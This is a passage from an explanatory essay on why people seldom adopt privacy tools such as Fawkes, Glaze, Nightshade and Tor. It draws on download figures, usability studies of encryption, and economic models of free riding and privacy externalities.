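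The American figure is 20.62% of the total, which implies about 6.6 million daily Tor users worldwide, or about one internet user in a thousand. Tor is free, more than two decades old, and highly regarded by people who care about privacy.

### What the download counts mean

The makers of Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade have occasionally published download totals. Fawkes went viral on the technology forum Hacker News soon after its code appeared in mid-July 2020, and had more than 100,000 downloads by 6 August, according to Tepper (2020), in *UChicago Researchers Made a Photo-Editing Tool That Hides Your Identity*. It passed 500,000 downloads by April 2021, which UChicago CS also reported, and 840,000 by May 2022. The team last updated the program that month, and BGR found no newer count.

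Glaze came out in March 2023 and passed one million downloads that July. Its creator, Ben Zhao, said in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that it reached five million in 21 months and later almost seven million. Nightshade came out in January 2024 and started much faster, with 50,000 downloads a day according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). Chicago magazine put Nightshade's total above two million in March 2025. In June 2025 the two art tools together had almost nine million downloads according to the University of Cambridge, or 8.8 million according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*.

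The average monthly pace follows from the intervals between these counts.

| Tool | Period | Downloads in the period | Approximate monthly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | First three weeks | 100,000 | 145,000 |
| Fawkes | August 2020 to April 2021 | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Fawkes | April 2021 to May 2022 | 340,000 | 26,000 |
| Glaze | March to July 2023 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| Glaze | July 2023 to December 2024 | 4 million | 235,000 |
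| Nightshade | First five days | 250,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nightshade | February 2024 to March 2025 | 1.75 million | 135,000 |

If many people were taking up these tools because others had, adoption should speed up early on. Adoption of Fawkes slowed to less than a fifth of its initial pace, as one would expect if people heard about it in a burst of news and then forgot it. Adoption of Glaze held nearly steady for almost two years, which also suggests weak imitation, although the pace could look just as steady when about half of the artists who might ever want the tool already have it.

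These are downloads, and the number of people who made them could be much smaller. One person may download a program for two computers, or again after each update, such as the one Fawkes released in early 2021 after Microsoft's face recognition service had begun to resist its cloaks. Others try a program on one picture and never open it again, and journalists and people trying to defeat the protection need copies too. Some downloads may never have worked. Fu reports, in a profile of the student who wrote Glaze's code, that many artists' computers may have been unable to run the program.

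The download count can also miss users. When the team realised that artists' computers were a problem, it released WebGlaze, which runs in a browser without a download. A single working copy can protect thousands of pictures, so the number of downloads isn't an upper limit on the number of protected images either.

Even if every one of Fawkes's 840,000 downloads had gone to a different American, only about 0.25% of the country would have had it. In the imaginary city of a million, a tool with that reach would spare about 16 victims of AI-made nudes, compared with 660 at 10% adoption. If each Fawkes user had cloaked 100 photos and Clearview had picked up all 84 million, they would make up under 3% of the more than three billion photos that BGR says Clearview had collected.

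The art tools have more downloads, but there are also more images to protect. Suppose Glaze's seven million downloads came from 2.3 million people, and half of them kept using it and protected 50 pictures each. They would have protected about 58 million pictures. LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers have used to train image generators, lists 5.8 billion images, so the protected pictures would equal about 1% of that number. None of the images in LAION-5B were protected with Glaze, because the dataset predates the tool.

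The comparison with billions matters for general training and data poisoning but much less for style imitation, because an illustrator who protects everything she posts gets whatever protection Glaze offers, no matter how few of her colleagues use it.

### News, rewards and friends

News can prompt people to seek protection. After Meta announced that it would use people's data to train AI, demand for WebGlaze rose so sharply that artists sometimes waited weeks or months for access, according to The Decoder's *Demand for Glaze's AI art protection soars*. The Glaze team checks by hand that each applicant is a real person, so people who applied because of the news had to wait.

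How much a burst of publicity raises long-term use of a tool depends on imitation. Suppose a scandal persuades 2% of the population to install each of the two illustrative tools on its first day. Ten years later, 6.8% of the population uses the tool that does not spread by imitation, compared with 4.9% without the scandal, so the scandal has added about as many users as it first brought in. The tool with q = 0.4 reaches 65% instead of 41%. One wave of headlines can therefore add many more users to a tool that people talk about than to a cloak.

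Makers might try to get the same effect by offering rewards. Online games have done this for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Some games give players an exclusive dance or extra space for items if they switch it on, and withdraw the reward if they switch it off. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* (Busse, Amft and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 462 gamers about which services they used and where they had two-factor authentication on. Among users of the three services that most prominently offered an incentive, between 71% and 84% had switched it on, compared with 48% of Facebook users and 13% of Reddit users.

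Yet 88% of the gamers said security motivated them, while 22% mentioned visual rewards and only 5% an advantage in play. People may underrate how much a reward sways them, but the gap between services has other possible explanations. Busse and colleagues recruited partly in forums devoted to those games, whose members may have spent hundreds of hours building up an account that thieves can sell. They also asked game studios for uptake figures from before and after a reward was introduced, which would have been much better evidence of whether rewards raise uptake, but no studio replied.

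Rewards also did less well outside games. In a second survey, of 288 people in the United States and Germany, a one-time payment was the most attractive offer and a set of chat stickers had little appeal. The team then showed designs to three small groups, 15 people in all. Participants liked a permanent shop discount, but some worried that a company offering a reward for a phone number might plan to sell the number. They also said that better explanations would often do more than rewards.

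The game rewards may work partly as advertising. When a player's character performs a dance available only to protected accounts, other players ask how to get it and learn about two-factor authentication. In the Bass model, the reward raises q as well as p. A website for artists could similarly put a badge on protected portfolios. However, Busse and colleagues warn that visible rewards also help attackers identify unprotected accounts.

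In Coopamootoo's third survey, participants rated statements such as "people who are important to me think that I should use" the tools on a list. Those who mostly used the simple tools felt significantly more of this encouragement for the simple list than for the advanced one. When Coopamootoo asked what would help them use the advanced tools, 36% wanted to know what the tools were or did, and fewer than 4% mentioned someone they knew or trusted using one. Friends may matter less than the Bass model suggests, or few participants may have ever met a Tor user and so had little reason to think of one.

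### Why ad blockers spread

Ad blockers are the best evidence that voluntary protection can reach a large part of a population. Of Coopamootoo's 907 participants, 694 said they used one very often. In Germany, ad blockers were the most popular protection method, ahead of simply being careful. Survey figures like these tend to overstate use, but even a quarter of the reported share would be 19%, far above any plausible figure for Fawkes.

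A user can see immediately whether an ad blocker is working, but a cloak gives no such sign. With an ad blocker, the ads disappear when the page reloads. If they come back, the user knows to update the blocker or try another. Someone looking over the user's shoulder can also notice the ad-free page and ask about it.

The effort is also very different. One installation covers every page the person visits afterwards, but a Fawkes user has to move each photo to a computer and process it before posting it, because there is no phone version. If that takes three minutes a photo, someone who posts 200 photos a year spends ten hours on it. Most people will not keep that up for a benefit they can't see.

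An ad blocker also works on the user's own device, without anyone else's help. Websites can detect some blockers and refuse to show their pages, but the visitor can then switch blockers or leave. Unlike someone who cloaks a photo, the visitor can respond after the other side has acted, and an ad that got through yesterday does no lasting harm. A browser opt-out signal is as easy to set up as an ad blocker, and a robots.txt file takes a website owner little more work, but both work only if the companies that receive the request respect it.

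Privacy may not be the main reason people use ad blockers. Many people dislike advertisements, and pages load faster without them. Some people also use VPNs for reasons other than privacy. One of Coopamootoo's participants used a VPN only to watch films that were available in the United States. The high figures for ad blockers therefore show that people will install protective software when it makes browsing more pleasant, but they are weaker evidence that people will install it for protection alone.

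Visible convenience isn't enough by itself. Password managers save typing every day, but they had just over half as many frequent users as ad blockers. Moving dozens of existing passwords into a new program takes time, and the user has to trust its maker with all of them. Locking a social media account is more like installing an ad blocker, because it takes a moment and immediately stops strangers from seeing the account. But the illustrator would also be hiding her account from future clients.

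A phone camera that cloaked every photo automatically would remove most of the work of cloaking. That would raise independent uptake and perhaps stop people from giving up, but users still couldn't see whether the cloak worked.

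## Why do people who want protection fail to get it?

Adoption figures measure how many people obtained a tool, but protection takes more than that. To protect her photos, the illustrator has to learn that the threat exists, find a tool that addresses it, trust the tool enough to use it, get it running, apply it to every picture, keep it up to date and check whether it worked. If, for illustration, four in five people completed each step, only 21% would complete all seven (0.8⁷). In practice, some steps are much harder than others. Researchers first saw people fail at similar steps with encrypted e-mail, long before cloaking tools existed.

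### Twelve people and an encryption program

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In PGP, an e-mail encryption program, each person has a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. Someone who wants to send a colleague an encrypted message therefore needs the colleague's public key.

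In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar tested PGP 5.0 because its interface looked good by the standards of ordinary software. Their 12 participants were experienced e-mail users with at least some college education. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted e-mail. Participants had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a researcher posing as the rest of the team sent them replies when they got stuck.

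Four of the 12 participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted while they were working out how to use the program. Two of them noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted the message automatically. Seven people encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't open it. Only two of them corrected this for the whole team before time ran out.

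With so few participants, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Even at 65%, about a third of educated people with a clear goal and a manual would fail after an hour and a half.

Some of the trouble came from PGP's interface. It showed each key pair as a single icon, and three participants worried that publishing it would reveal their private keys. A better icon could fix that. Another participant generated a new key pair for each of his colleagues, and continued even after they replied that they couldn't read his message. He had misunderstood what keys were for, which is harder to fix by redesigning an icon.

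Later software did not solve the problem. *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015) tested whether ten pairs of people could write to each other with Mailvelope, a PGP tool that works inside ordinary webmail. Nine failed. BuzzFeed News reported that only one of those nine managed to exchange public keys, and that a participant would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead.

Whitten and Tygar also described the barn door property. Once someone has left a secret unprotected, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't read it. The same applies to photos. If the illustrator posts 200 photos a year and has a 1% chance of forgetting to cloak each one, her chance of cloaking them all is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰), and a single uncloaked photo can be enough for a face search system.

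### Missing contacts and mistaken beliefs

By 2017 messaging apps such as WhatsApp handled encryption keys without involving the user. Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, interviewed 60 people in the United Kingdom about how they chose such apps. Participants complained about usability, but it was seldom the main reason they stopped using a tool. Fifty said the apps they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. Twenty thought Telegram was more secure than WhatsApp but used WhatsApp because Telegram didn't offer calls.

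Many also misunderstood the protection. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, while with client-server encryption, the company that carries it can read it too. Fifty-seven of the 60 couldn't distinguish the two. One woman had installed Telegram because her father told her it was safe from eavesdropping by service providers. She trusted it and used it every day, but never in Secret Chat, the only mode with end-to-end encryption, so Telegram could still read her messages.

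Others saw no point in trying. All but two participants believed that no secure app could stop a technically skilled attacker. One thought it was pointless to protect data that companies already had.

These interviews don't necessarily contradict Whitten and Tygar, who blamed the interface, because the two studies covered different steps. Whitten and Tygar gave people a tool and a reason to use it, then measured whether they could. Abu-Salma and colleagues asked people why they had chosen their tools. None of the 60 participants used PGP, so they had not reached the point where its interface could stop them. Two-thirds of the participants were students, and the study was meant to explore people's reasons, not to estimate how common those reasons are.

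Having the right app isn't enough either. In *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools*, Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) suggested that the main problem might now be that people who already have encrypted apps still send sensitive information through less secure ones, rather than low adoption. The illustrator does something similar if she has Fawkes on her laptop but posts a picture straight from her phone.

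Cloaking avoids one obstacle that encryption faced, because the illustrator can cloak a photo without her friends having the same program. A good explanation might have persuaded people who wrongly thought encryption was futile to use it, but those who doubt that a cloak will protect them for long are often right, so a good explanation could put them off.

### Cloaking one's own face

*On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy* (Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues, 2021) lists what a protective perturbation needs for ordinary people to use it on pictures they store or share online. It has to work without knowledge of the recognition system, leave the picture recognisable to people, need little computing power or storage, let the owner recover the original, and work on existing services without their cooperation. Earlier methods missed several of these requirements. Some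 assumed that users had full access to the system they wanted to fool, and others required them to train large neural networks.

One of the team's own methods reduced the work by computing a single perturbation and using it on many photos. It defeated face recognition more than 85% of the time, but the team also found an effective way to counter it. Repeating a pattern across a person's photos probably gives an attacker more information. If so, saving the user effort also makes the protection easier to remove.

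Fawkes and LowKey can take up to 15 minutes to cloak one photo, according to *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)* (Logas, Garg and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, cloaking 200 photos a year would take 50 hours of processing. The illustrator could do something else while the photos processed, but she would have to wait to post them.

To learn how people felt about the result, Logas and colleagues asked 15 adults to bring photos they had considered sharing but held back for privacy reasons, so the participants were the kind of people cloaks are for. Each participant ran a photo through two cloaking tools, Fawkes and LowKey, and through two others, one that pixelated the face and one that covered it with an emoji.

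Only one of the 15 participants reacted positively to the cloaked version of her face. She was a transgender woman who had not had facial surgery, and she liked how the software had softened her brow and jaw. Others said the cloaks made them look ill, wrinkled or like a zombie. One had spent about 40 minutes on make-up, and LowKey gave them what looked like a moustache.

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025), which proposes a competing method, argues that small changes to a face matter little on social media because friends don't compare the picture with the original. That may be true of friends, but the person deciding whether to post the picture has the original and knows her own face better than they do.

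*Face-Off* (2020), an earlier study, found people much more willing to post altered photos. Participants uploaded a photo of their choice to a website and received a version with a perturbation of random strength. At every strength, nearly all the privacy-conscious participants said they would post the altered photo. The two studies used different cloaks, and Logas and colleagues had asked for photos that people were already nervous about. Fifteen interviews are too few to show which reaction is more typical. Both studies recorded what people said they would do. A better test would put a cloak in the share menu of people's phones and count how many photos they posted with it over several months.

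### No sign that it worked

Whitten and Tygar also listed a lack of feedback among the problems that make security software hard to design. This problem is worse for cloaks than for encryption, since an encrypted message at least looks scrambled. Several people interviewed by Logas and colleagues doubted that the cloaks did anything, one of them "because I can still see who the person is", though cloaks are meant to leave the person recognizable to human viewers. Some felt safer with heavy pixelation, whose effect they could see.

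Even if the illustrator could test against the right recognition system, she would also need to test the copy that strangers download. Platforms often compress uploads, so that copy may be less protected than the one on her laptop.

Users also have to keep the tool up to date. Anyone who missed the news of the 2021 Fawkes update would have kept posting photos with the old cloak. Artists already face this kind of upkeep with other software. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. One had avoided updating Photoshop for a long time and still had to keep switching off new features. These artists are motivated, since 92% strongly disliked generative AI. But Jiang and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how people use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, so nobody knows how many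 motivated artists protect everything they post.

### Filters that people like

If people dislike faint distortions of their faces, a tool could make a change that they would choose anyway. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, trained software to imitate popular Instagram filters while also confusing face recognition. They showed 630 people a stranger's photo, most of them next to an altered version, and asked how acceptable the second picture was. A black-and-white filter called Moon scored significantly higher than both Fawkes and LowKey in each of two rounds, although it changed the picture the most. LowKey changed it the least and was among the least acceptable. The other three filters had less consistent results, and none was significantly ahead of LowKey in the second round.

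The team trained one version of each filter to fool a single recognition system, ArcFace, and another to fool both ArcFace and VGGFace. They trained neither version against a third system, Facenet. The table gives the share of altered photos that each system still matched with the original.

| Protection | ArcFace | VGGFace | Facenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97% | 97% | 47% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 86% | 99.7% | 52% |
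| Moon, trained on one system | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87% |
| Moon, trained on two systems | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Participants saw only the filters trained on one system. That version of the Moon filter failed almost completely against VGGFace and did worse than Fawkes against Facenet. The stronger filters sometimes altered a person's nose or left ghostly shapes around the person, and the team excluded these filters from the user study because it assumed people would object. So the study shows that people accept a filter that fools one known system, but it didn't test whether they would accept one that also fools an unfamiliar system.

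The test in the table is hard because it compares a photo with its own original. On different photos of the same person, the stronger filters did about as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes. Protection fell if both photos had the same filter, so a searcher who guessed the user's filter could weaken the protection by applying it too.

The acceptability scores also don't measure whether people believed the filter would protect them. Logas and colleagues built the scale by cutting 106 candidate statements down to eight, and they dropped every statement about confidence in the filter because confidence was a separate question. A filter can therefore score well with people who like how it looks but doubt that it works.

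### Is the effort worth it?

People who give up halfway may be making a reasonable choice. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that this is true of many people who ignore security advice, because everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it, but only a few of them would ever have become victims.

Herley gave the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more of users' time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

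The same reasoning applies to cloaks. Suppose the illustrator has a 1% chance each year that someone will misuse her photos, and that cloaking cuts the risk by 30%, the illustrative figure used earlier. Cloaking then lowers her risk by 0.3 percentage points and takes the ten hours a year estimated earlier. That is worthwhile only if she would give up more than 3,300 hours, over a year and a half of full-time work, to avoid the harm. For someone with a 10% risk, perhaps because a former partner has threatened her, the threshold is about 330 hours.

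Many people would give up a great deal of time to avoid a fake nude of themselves, so hours are a crude measure of that harm. Herley's calculation uses averages and gives no guidance for people at high risk. People also need a rough idea of their own risk to choose sensibly, and most have no way to estimate it. But Herley's argument explains why a sensible person might download Fawkes, try it on three photos and never open it again.

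People also have to choose which advice to follow. Elissa Redmiles and colleagues collected 1,264 documents of online security and privacy advice for *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020) and found 374 different recommendations. They asked 1,586 users and 41 security professionals to assess the advice. Users found most of it at least somewhat clear and practical. The professionals judged 89% of the recommendations effective, but they placed 118 of them among the top five things a user should do, so an ordinary person still doesn't know where to start.

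The study predates most AI self-protection tools, so the illustrator now also has to weigh Glaze, Fawkes and a PimEyes opt-out against better passwords and software updates. She may also not know about some of the measures available to her. In a survey of 203 artists, most had never heard of robots.txt.

### What better design can do

Herley's argument depends on how much effort protection takes, and designers can reduce that. The AuraMask filters take one to three seconds a photo because the software learns in advance how to alter faces, rather than starting afresh with each one. At two seconds each, filtering 200 photos a year takes less than seven minutes. If such a filter cut her risk by the same 30%, it would be worth the illustrator's time if she would give up about 37 hours, roughly a working week, to avoid the harm.

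Software can also help with the first step by noticing the threat for the user. *Imago Obscura* (Monteiro, Wu and Das, 2025) presents an AI image editor that points out privacy risks in a picture someone plans to share and helps to reduce them. Automation has also helped with encrypted e-mail. Abu-Salma and colleagues describe a system by Garfinkel and Miller that let people send protected e-mails easily by creating and managing keys automatically.

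But automation can reduce trust. In another study that Abu-Salma and colleagues review, people found two encrypted e-mail systems usable but trusted one more because they could see the scrambled text. Designers could give cloaks a visible sign by running each finished photo through several freely available recognition systems and showing the user how many still recognised her. A bad score would be a reason not to rely on the cloak, but a good score would be much weaker evidence that it works, because a face search company may use a different system. One person whom Logas and colleagues interviewed worried that visible changes to a photo might similarly mislead people about how much protection they had.

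Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that their filters can't guarantee protection. They think the filters are still useful for buying time, making mass searches harder and expressing protest, provided that users understand the limits. These aims are easier to meet than hiding a face permanently. Users also have an innocent explanation for using a black-and-white filter, because anyone might choose one for its looks.

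People may not adopt a tool even when it is easy to use. *A Comparative Usability Study of Two-Factor Authentication* (De Cristofaro, Du and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 219 people who used two-factor authentication. They rated it highly usable whether the code came from a small device, a text message or an app. Years later, only 13% of the Reddit users in the survey of gamers had turned it on for Reddit. The 2013 survey covered only existing users, some of whom had to use it for an employer or bank, so people who had tried it and given up might have rated it lower. Still, the gap suggests that making protection easy doesn't make people want it.

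### Who is left out

The people in these studies were probably better able to protect themselves than most people. All of Whitten and Tygar's participants had been to college, and several of the later studies recruited through websites whose users are comfortable with computers. Someone who owns only a phone can't run Fawkes, and ten hours a year is a much larger sacrifice for a parent with two jobs than for a student.

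Disability can add more steps. *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (Das, Firuj and colleagues, 2026) explains that blind and visually impaired people may share photos that accidentally contain something sensitive. A blind user would also need help from a person or software to check whether a cloak had made her face look odd. For some people, a visible cloak is a risk. The transgender woman who liked her cloaked photo still worried that friends and family would ask about it, because explaining why she needed privacy could be dangerous.

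Children have the least control. Parents, schools and sports clubs post their pictures, often before they are old enough to object, and a child can't cloak a photo on a school's website. Some parents take precautions. One person interviewed by Logas and colleagues had a friend who covered her children's faces with emojis before posting, which removes the face from the picture and needs no special software. Logas and colleagues interviewed only adults, as did Abu-Salma and colleagues in 2017, so their findings are weak evidence of how a 13-year-old would cope with these tools.

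Other people learn about the threat only after someone has targeted them. A teenager who finds that a classmate has made a fake nude from her profile picture can lock her account and cloak every photo she posts from then on, but the classmate still has the original photo and the fake, and can send either to anyone.

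## Does one person's protection help or harm others?

The illustrator's account includes holiday photos of her friends. Locking it hides them too, while leaving it open exposes them, however careful they have been with their own accounts. Economists call such an effect on people who had no say in it an externality. People choosing a tool usually consider what it does for them and not its effects on others, so their combined choices can be far from what would suit them as a group.

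### Three ways effort can combine

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) distinguishes three ways a system's security can depend on the efforts of many people, using city walls as an illustration. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and attackers climb it at the lowest point, so only the smallest effort matters. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

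Each person gains a value v if the system holds and pays a cost c for each unit of effort. If x is her own effort, F is the combined effort (the sum, the minimum or the maximum) and P(F) is the chance that the system holds, her payoff is

v × P(F) − c × x

She will add effort as long as the extra security is worth more to her than the extra effort costs.

### Free riding

Suppose everyone's effort adds up to a total F, which gives the group security P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so each added unit of effort helps less than the one before. Suppose also that full security is worth v to each person, that a unit of effort is a burden of c, and that v/c = 2. More effort raises P at the rate e^(−F), so each person stops adding effort when v × e^(−F) = c. At that point e^(−F) = 1/2, and the group has 50% security.

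That condition does not depend on the number of people. Once others have supplied enough effort for 50%, nobody gains by adding more. In a group of 100, 99 could therefore be free riders, people who benefit from others' effort without contributing.

An extra unit of effort benefits all n members, so the group as a whole should keep adding effort until n × v × e^(−F) = c, which gives security of 1 − 1/(2n).

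| People in the group | Security from voluntary effort | Security that is best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 99.5% |

To reach the better result, 100 people sharing the work equally would each have to do about eight times as much as before, but that is still only 0.053 units. With c = 1 and v = 2, each person's payoff would rise from 0.99 to 1.94. They miss this gain because each would bear the full burden of her own extra effort and receive only a hundredth of the benefit.

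The result is more lopsided when people differ in how much they care. Varian shows that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then does all the work. If one of the 100 has a ratio of 10 instead of 2, she supplies enough effort for 90% security, and the other 99 are much safer than before despite doing nothing.

The smooth curve may overstate how well voluntary effort works. Data poisoning might have no effect on a large model until a substantial share of its training data is poisoned, in which case the first thousand artists to poison their work would gain nothing. A person who expects few others to join would then have no reason to start, however much she cares.

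### When the smallest effort decides

In the weakest-link case, the group is only as secure as its least protected member, so nobody can free-ride. Varian found that identical people then reach the best result for the group on their own. Raising the group's security by one unit requires every member to add a unit, so the group's benefit and cost both grow with its size, and each member faces the same trade-off as the group. In the example, the level people choose and the level best for the group are both 50%, whether the group has two members or a million.

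But Varian also points out that zero effort is stable too, because nobody has a reason to act if everyone else does nothing. He considers the higher-effort outcome more likely because everybody prefers it. It is the only outcome if people act in turn and can see what those before them did. With cloaking, people can't see what others did, since a cloaked photo looks like any other.

The problem is worse when people's costs differ. Suppose 99 people have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of 1.8, perhaps because she has an old phone and little spare time. She stops at 10% security, and the others have no reason to go further than she does. The best level for the group is almost 50%. Moving there would leave her worse off by about 0.25, but the other 99 would gain a total of about 21, so they could pay her several times her loss and still be much better off. The group's money is best spent here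 on helping the least able member, whereas in the total-effort case it would be better spent on supporting the person who can do the work at the lowest cost.

When protection is harder for some people than for others, a larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds it very easy and someone who finds it very hard. A larger group therefore tends to be more secure if security depends on everyone's combined effort, but less secure if it depends on the least protected person.

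### Who should bear the cost of failure?

Varian also considered how a court or regulator could correct too little effort. In the total-effort case, it should fine the person who can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, whom economists of law call the least-cost avoider. If the system failed, she would owe an amount equal to everyone else's loss, which is 198 in the group of 100 (99 people × 2). Her interest would then match the group's, and she would supply enough effort for 99.5% security.

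For bulk scraping, this party is more likely to be the platform than any user, since the platform can limit downloads for all users at once. For a picture taken at a social gathering, this party may be the friend who decides whether to post it.

Varian cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell, who showed that the doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances, including the total-effort case. If a rule also compensates victims in full, they have no reason to protect themselves. This does no harm if their effort wasn't needed, but it removes all protection in a weakest-link case. In that case, a court would do better to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fell below it. But the court would have to know what reasonable care is, which is not obvious for a tool that a new image model may defeat next year.

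### Which tools give others a free ride?

Free riding can explain low adoption only where one person's effort benefits others. The measures people use against AI misuse vary a great deal in how much one person's use benefits others.

| Measure | Who benefits when one person takes it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning art to spoil a general image generator | If it works, every artist the generator could imitate | Total effort |
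| Keeping a group photo offline | Everyone in the photo, provided the others do the same | Weakest link |
| Winning a court order against a face database | Everyone in the database | Best shot |
| Joining an anonymity network | All its other users | A crowd |
| Cloaking one's own portraits | Almost only the person herself | None |

A friend's Fawkes cloak does not hide the illustrator, so she can't be skipping Fawkes because she expects her friends' cloaks to protect her. Effort, doubt that the tool works, and the lack of any visible result are much better explanations. The usual remedies for free riding, such as subsidies and fines, therefore address a problem that cloaks mostly do not have. A cloak that worked and took no effort might spread without them.

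Cloaks have some smaller effects on others. Cloaked photos are less likely to draw police attention to a user when millions of people cloak theirs, but more users also give face search companies more reason to build a countermeasure.

A successful cloak could even harm a stranger, because a search for the illustrator's real face may return the stranger's name. A strict match threshold would prevent most such errors, but the cloak's user can't choose it.

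### Hiding in a crowd

Anonymity networks such as Tor depend on other users in a way that cloaks and encryption do not. Dingledine and Mathewson explain in *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006) that two people who both use an encryption program properly can keep a message secret on their own, but hiding who is talking to whom takes other people. An eavesdropper may see that Alice, Bob and Carol are all using the network without knowing which of them is contacting Dave. The people who might be contacting him form the anonymity set. If all of them are equally likely, the eavesdropper guesses correctly one time in three with a set of three people, and one time in 1,000 with a set of 1,000.

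Each new user of an anonymity network protects the existing ones, even if they never communicate. For the same reason, nobody can build such a network for private use. If a government agency ran one only for its own staff, observers would know that any connection leaving it came from the agency.

Using the network and running it are separate contributions. Volunteers use their own money and bandwidth to run the relays that pass traffic along. An early version of the economic model, Free Haven's *current draft, econymics paper* (2002), gives an example of what a volunteer gets in return. A message passes through three relays, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of controlling each. The chance of controlling all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the sender runs the first relay herself and has it hold 50 messages before sending them on together, the worst-case risk falls to one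 in 5,000, because the attacker would need to control the other two relays and would then have only a one-in-50 chance of picking out her message.

People with a lot to hide have a personal reason to contribute to the network. But if too many of them decide it is already safe enough and stop running relays, it could break down, and everyone would have to go back to ordinary channels.

People who use an anonymity network without running any part of it are free riders in Varian's sense, but their traffic helps hide other users. In their slides for *On the Economics of Anonymity*, Acquisti, Dingledine and Syverson point out that users who place a high value on anonymity want some free riding for this reason. Too much free riding is a problem, because someone has to carry the traffic.

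Careless users don't provide the same cover. Before a browser connects to a website, it looks up the site's address, and a badly configured program may do this outside Tor. Suppose Bob's program makes that mistake every time. An observer who sees an anonymous visit to Alice's site without a lookup from Bob then knows the visitor is not Bob. Dingledine and Mathewson conclude that experienced users benefit from making the software easy for beginners. They also warn against giving users too many settings, because someone who picks an unusual one stands out.

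Photo protection may instead work better when people's choices vary. If everyone chose the same AuraMask filter, a searcher would know which one to apply to weaken the protection.

### Photos that friends post

The illustrator appears in 50 photos that other people hold, from weddings, a former job and a sports club. Suppose each photo has a 95% chance of being protected, meaning that it stays off the public web or is posted only with a cloak that works. The chance that all 50 are protected is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. For a 50% chance of keeping them all out of a face database, each photo would need a 98.6% chance of being protected. For a 90% chance, each would need 99.8%.

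This is worse than Varian's weakest-link case, where security is as good as the smallest effort and would be 95% if everyone were equally careful. Here each photo can fail separately, so small risks add up even when nobody is especially careless. This matters because a single unprotected photo can be enough for face search.

The calculation assumes that protection fails independently for each photo, which is probably too pessimistic. If ten friends hold five photos each, and each friend has a 95% chance of being careful with all five and is otherwise careless with all of them, the chance that everything stays protected is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. In that case, the most effective step might be to talk to the one or two friends who post everything.

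Posting a friend's picture differs from free riding because the poster enjoys sharing it while most of the risk falls on the friend. Stronger concern about their own privacy might not change what people post, since the poster may not mind being in a face database herself. Fairfield and Engel (2015) argue in *Privacy as a Public Good* that the law has overlooked this problem by treating personal data as each individual's own to protect. Someone who is careless with data also exposes others without their consent. Theory predicts that if people look after only their own interests, there will be too little privacy, even if they all value it equally.

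### What other people's data reveals

People can expose someone else by sharing data only about themselves. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys information from users with similar traits. When one user sells, the platform also learns about the others.

Their introductory example has two users. Full information about a user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 0.5, and the second user's value can vary. In this illustration it is 2, and the correlation between the two users' traits is 0.9. If neither sold her data, nobody would lose anything. But the platform can offer the first user slightly more than 0.5, and she will accept.

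The first user's data also reveals 81% (0.9²) of what the second user wanted to hide. The second user has only 19% left to protect, so she will sell for 0.38 (2 × 0.19). Once she sells, the same reasoning applies to the first user, whose price falls to 0.095. The platform pays 0.475 for information that the two users valued at 2.5 and that is worth 2 to it. The three together are 0.5 worse off than if neither user had sold, although each user made a sensible decision given what the other did.

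Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people can care about privacy and still give their data away for almost nothing, though economists often cite this behavior as evidence that they don't care. In the example, the second user accepts a low price because someone else has already revealed most of her information. The person in the encryption interviews who saw no point in protecting data that companies already had reasoned in much the same way.

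Differences between people cause most of the damage here too. If everyone places a low value on privacy, selling data is efficient, and if everyone places a high enough value on it, nobody sells. The worst outcomes occur when people who don't mind sharing resemble people who mind a great deal. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Taxes adjusted to each person could solve it, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider them impractical. They suggest instead that an intermediary transform the data to remove what it reveals about other people before a platform gets it.

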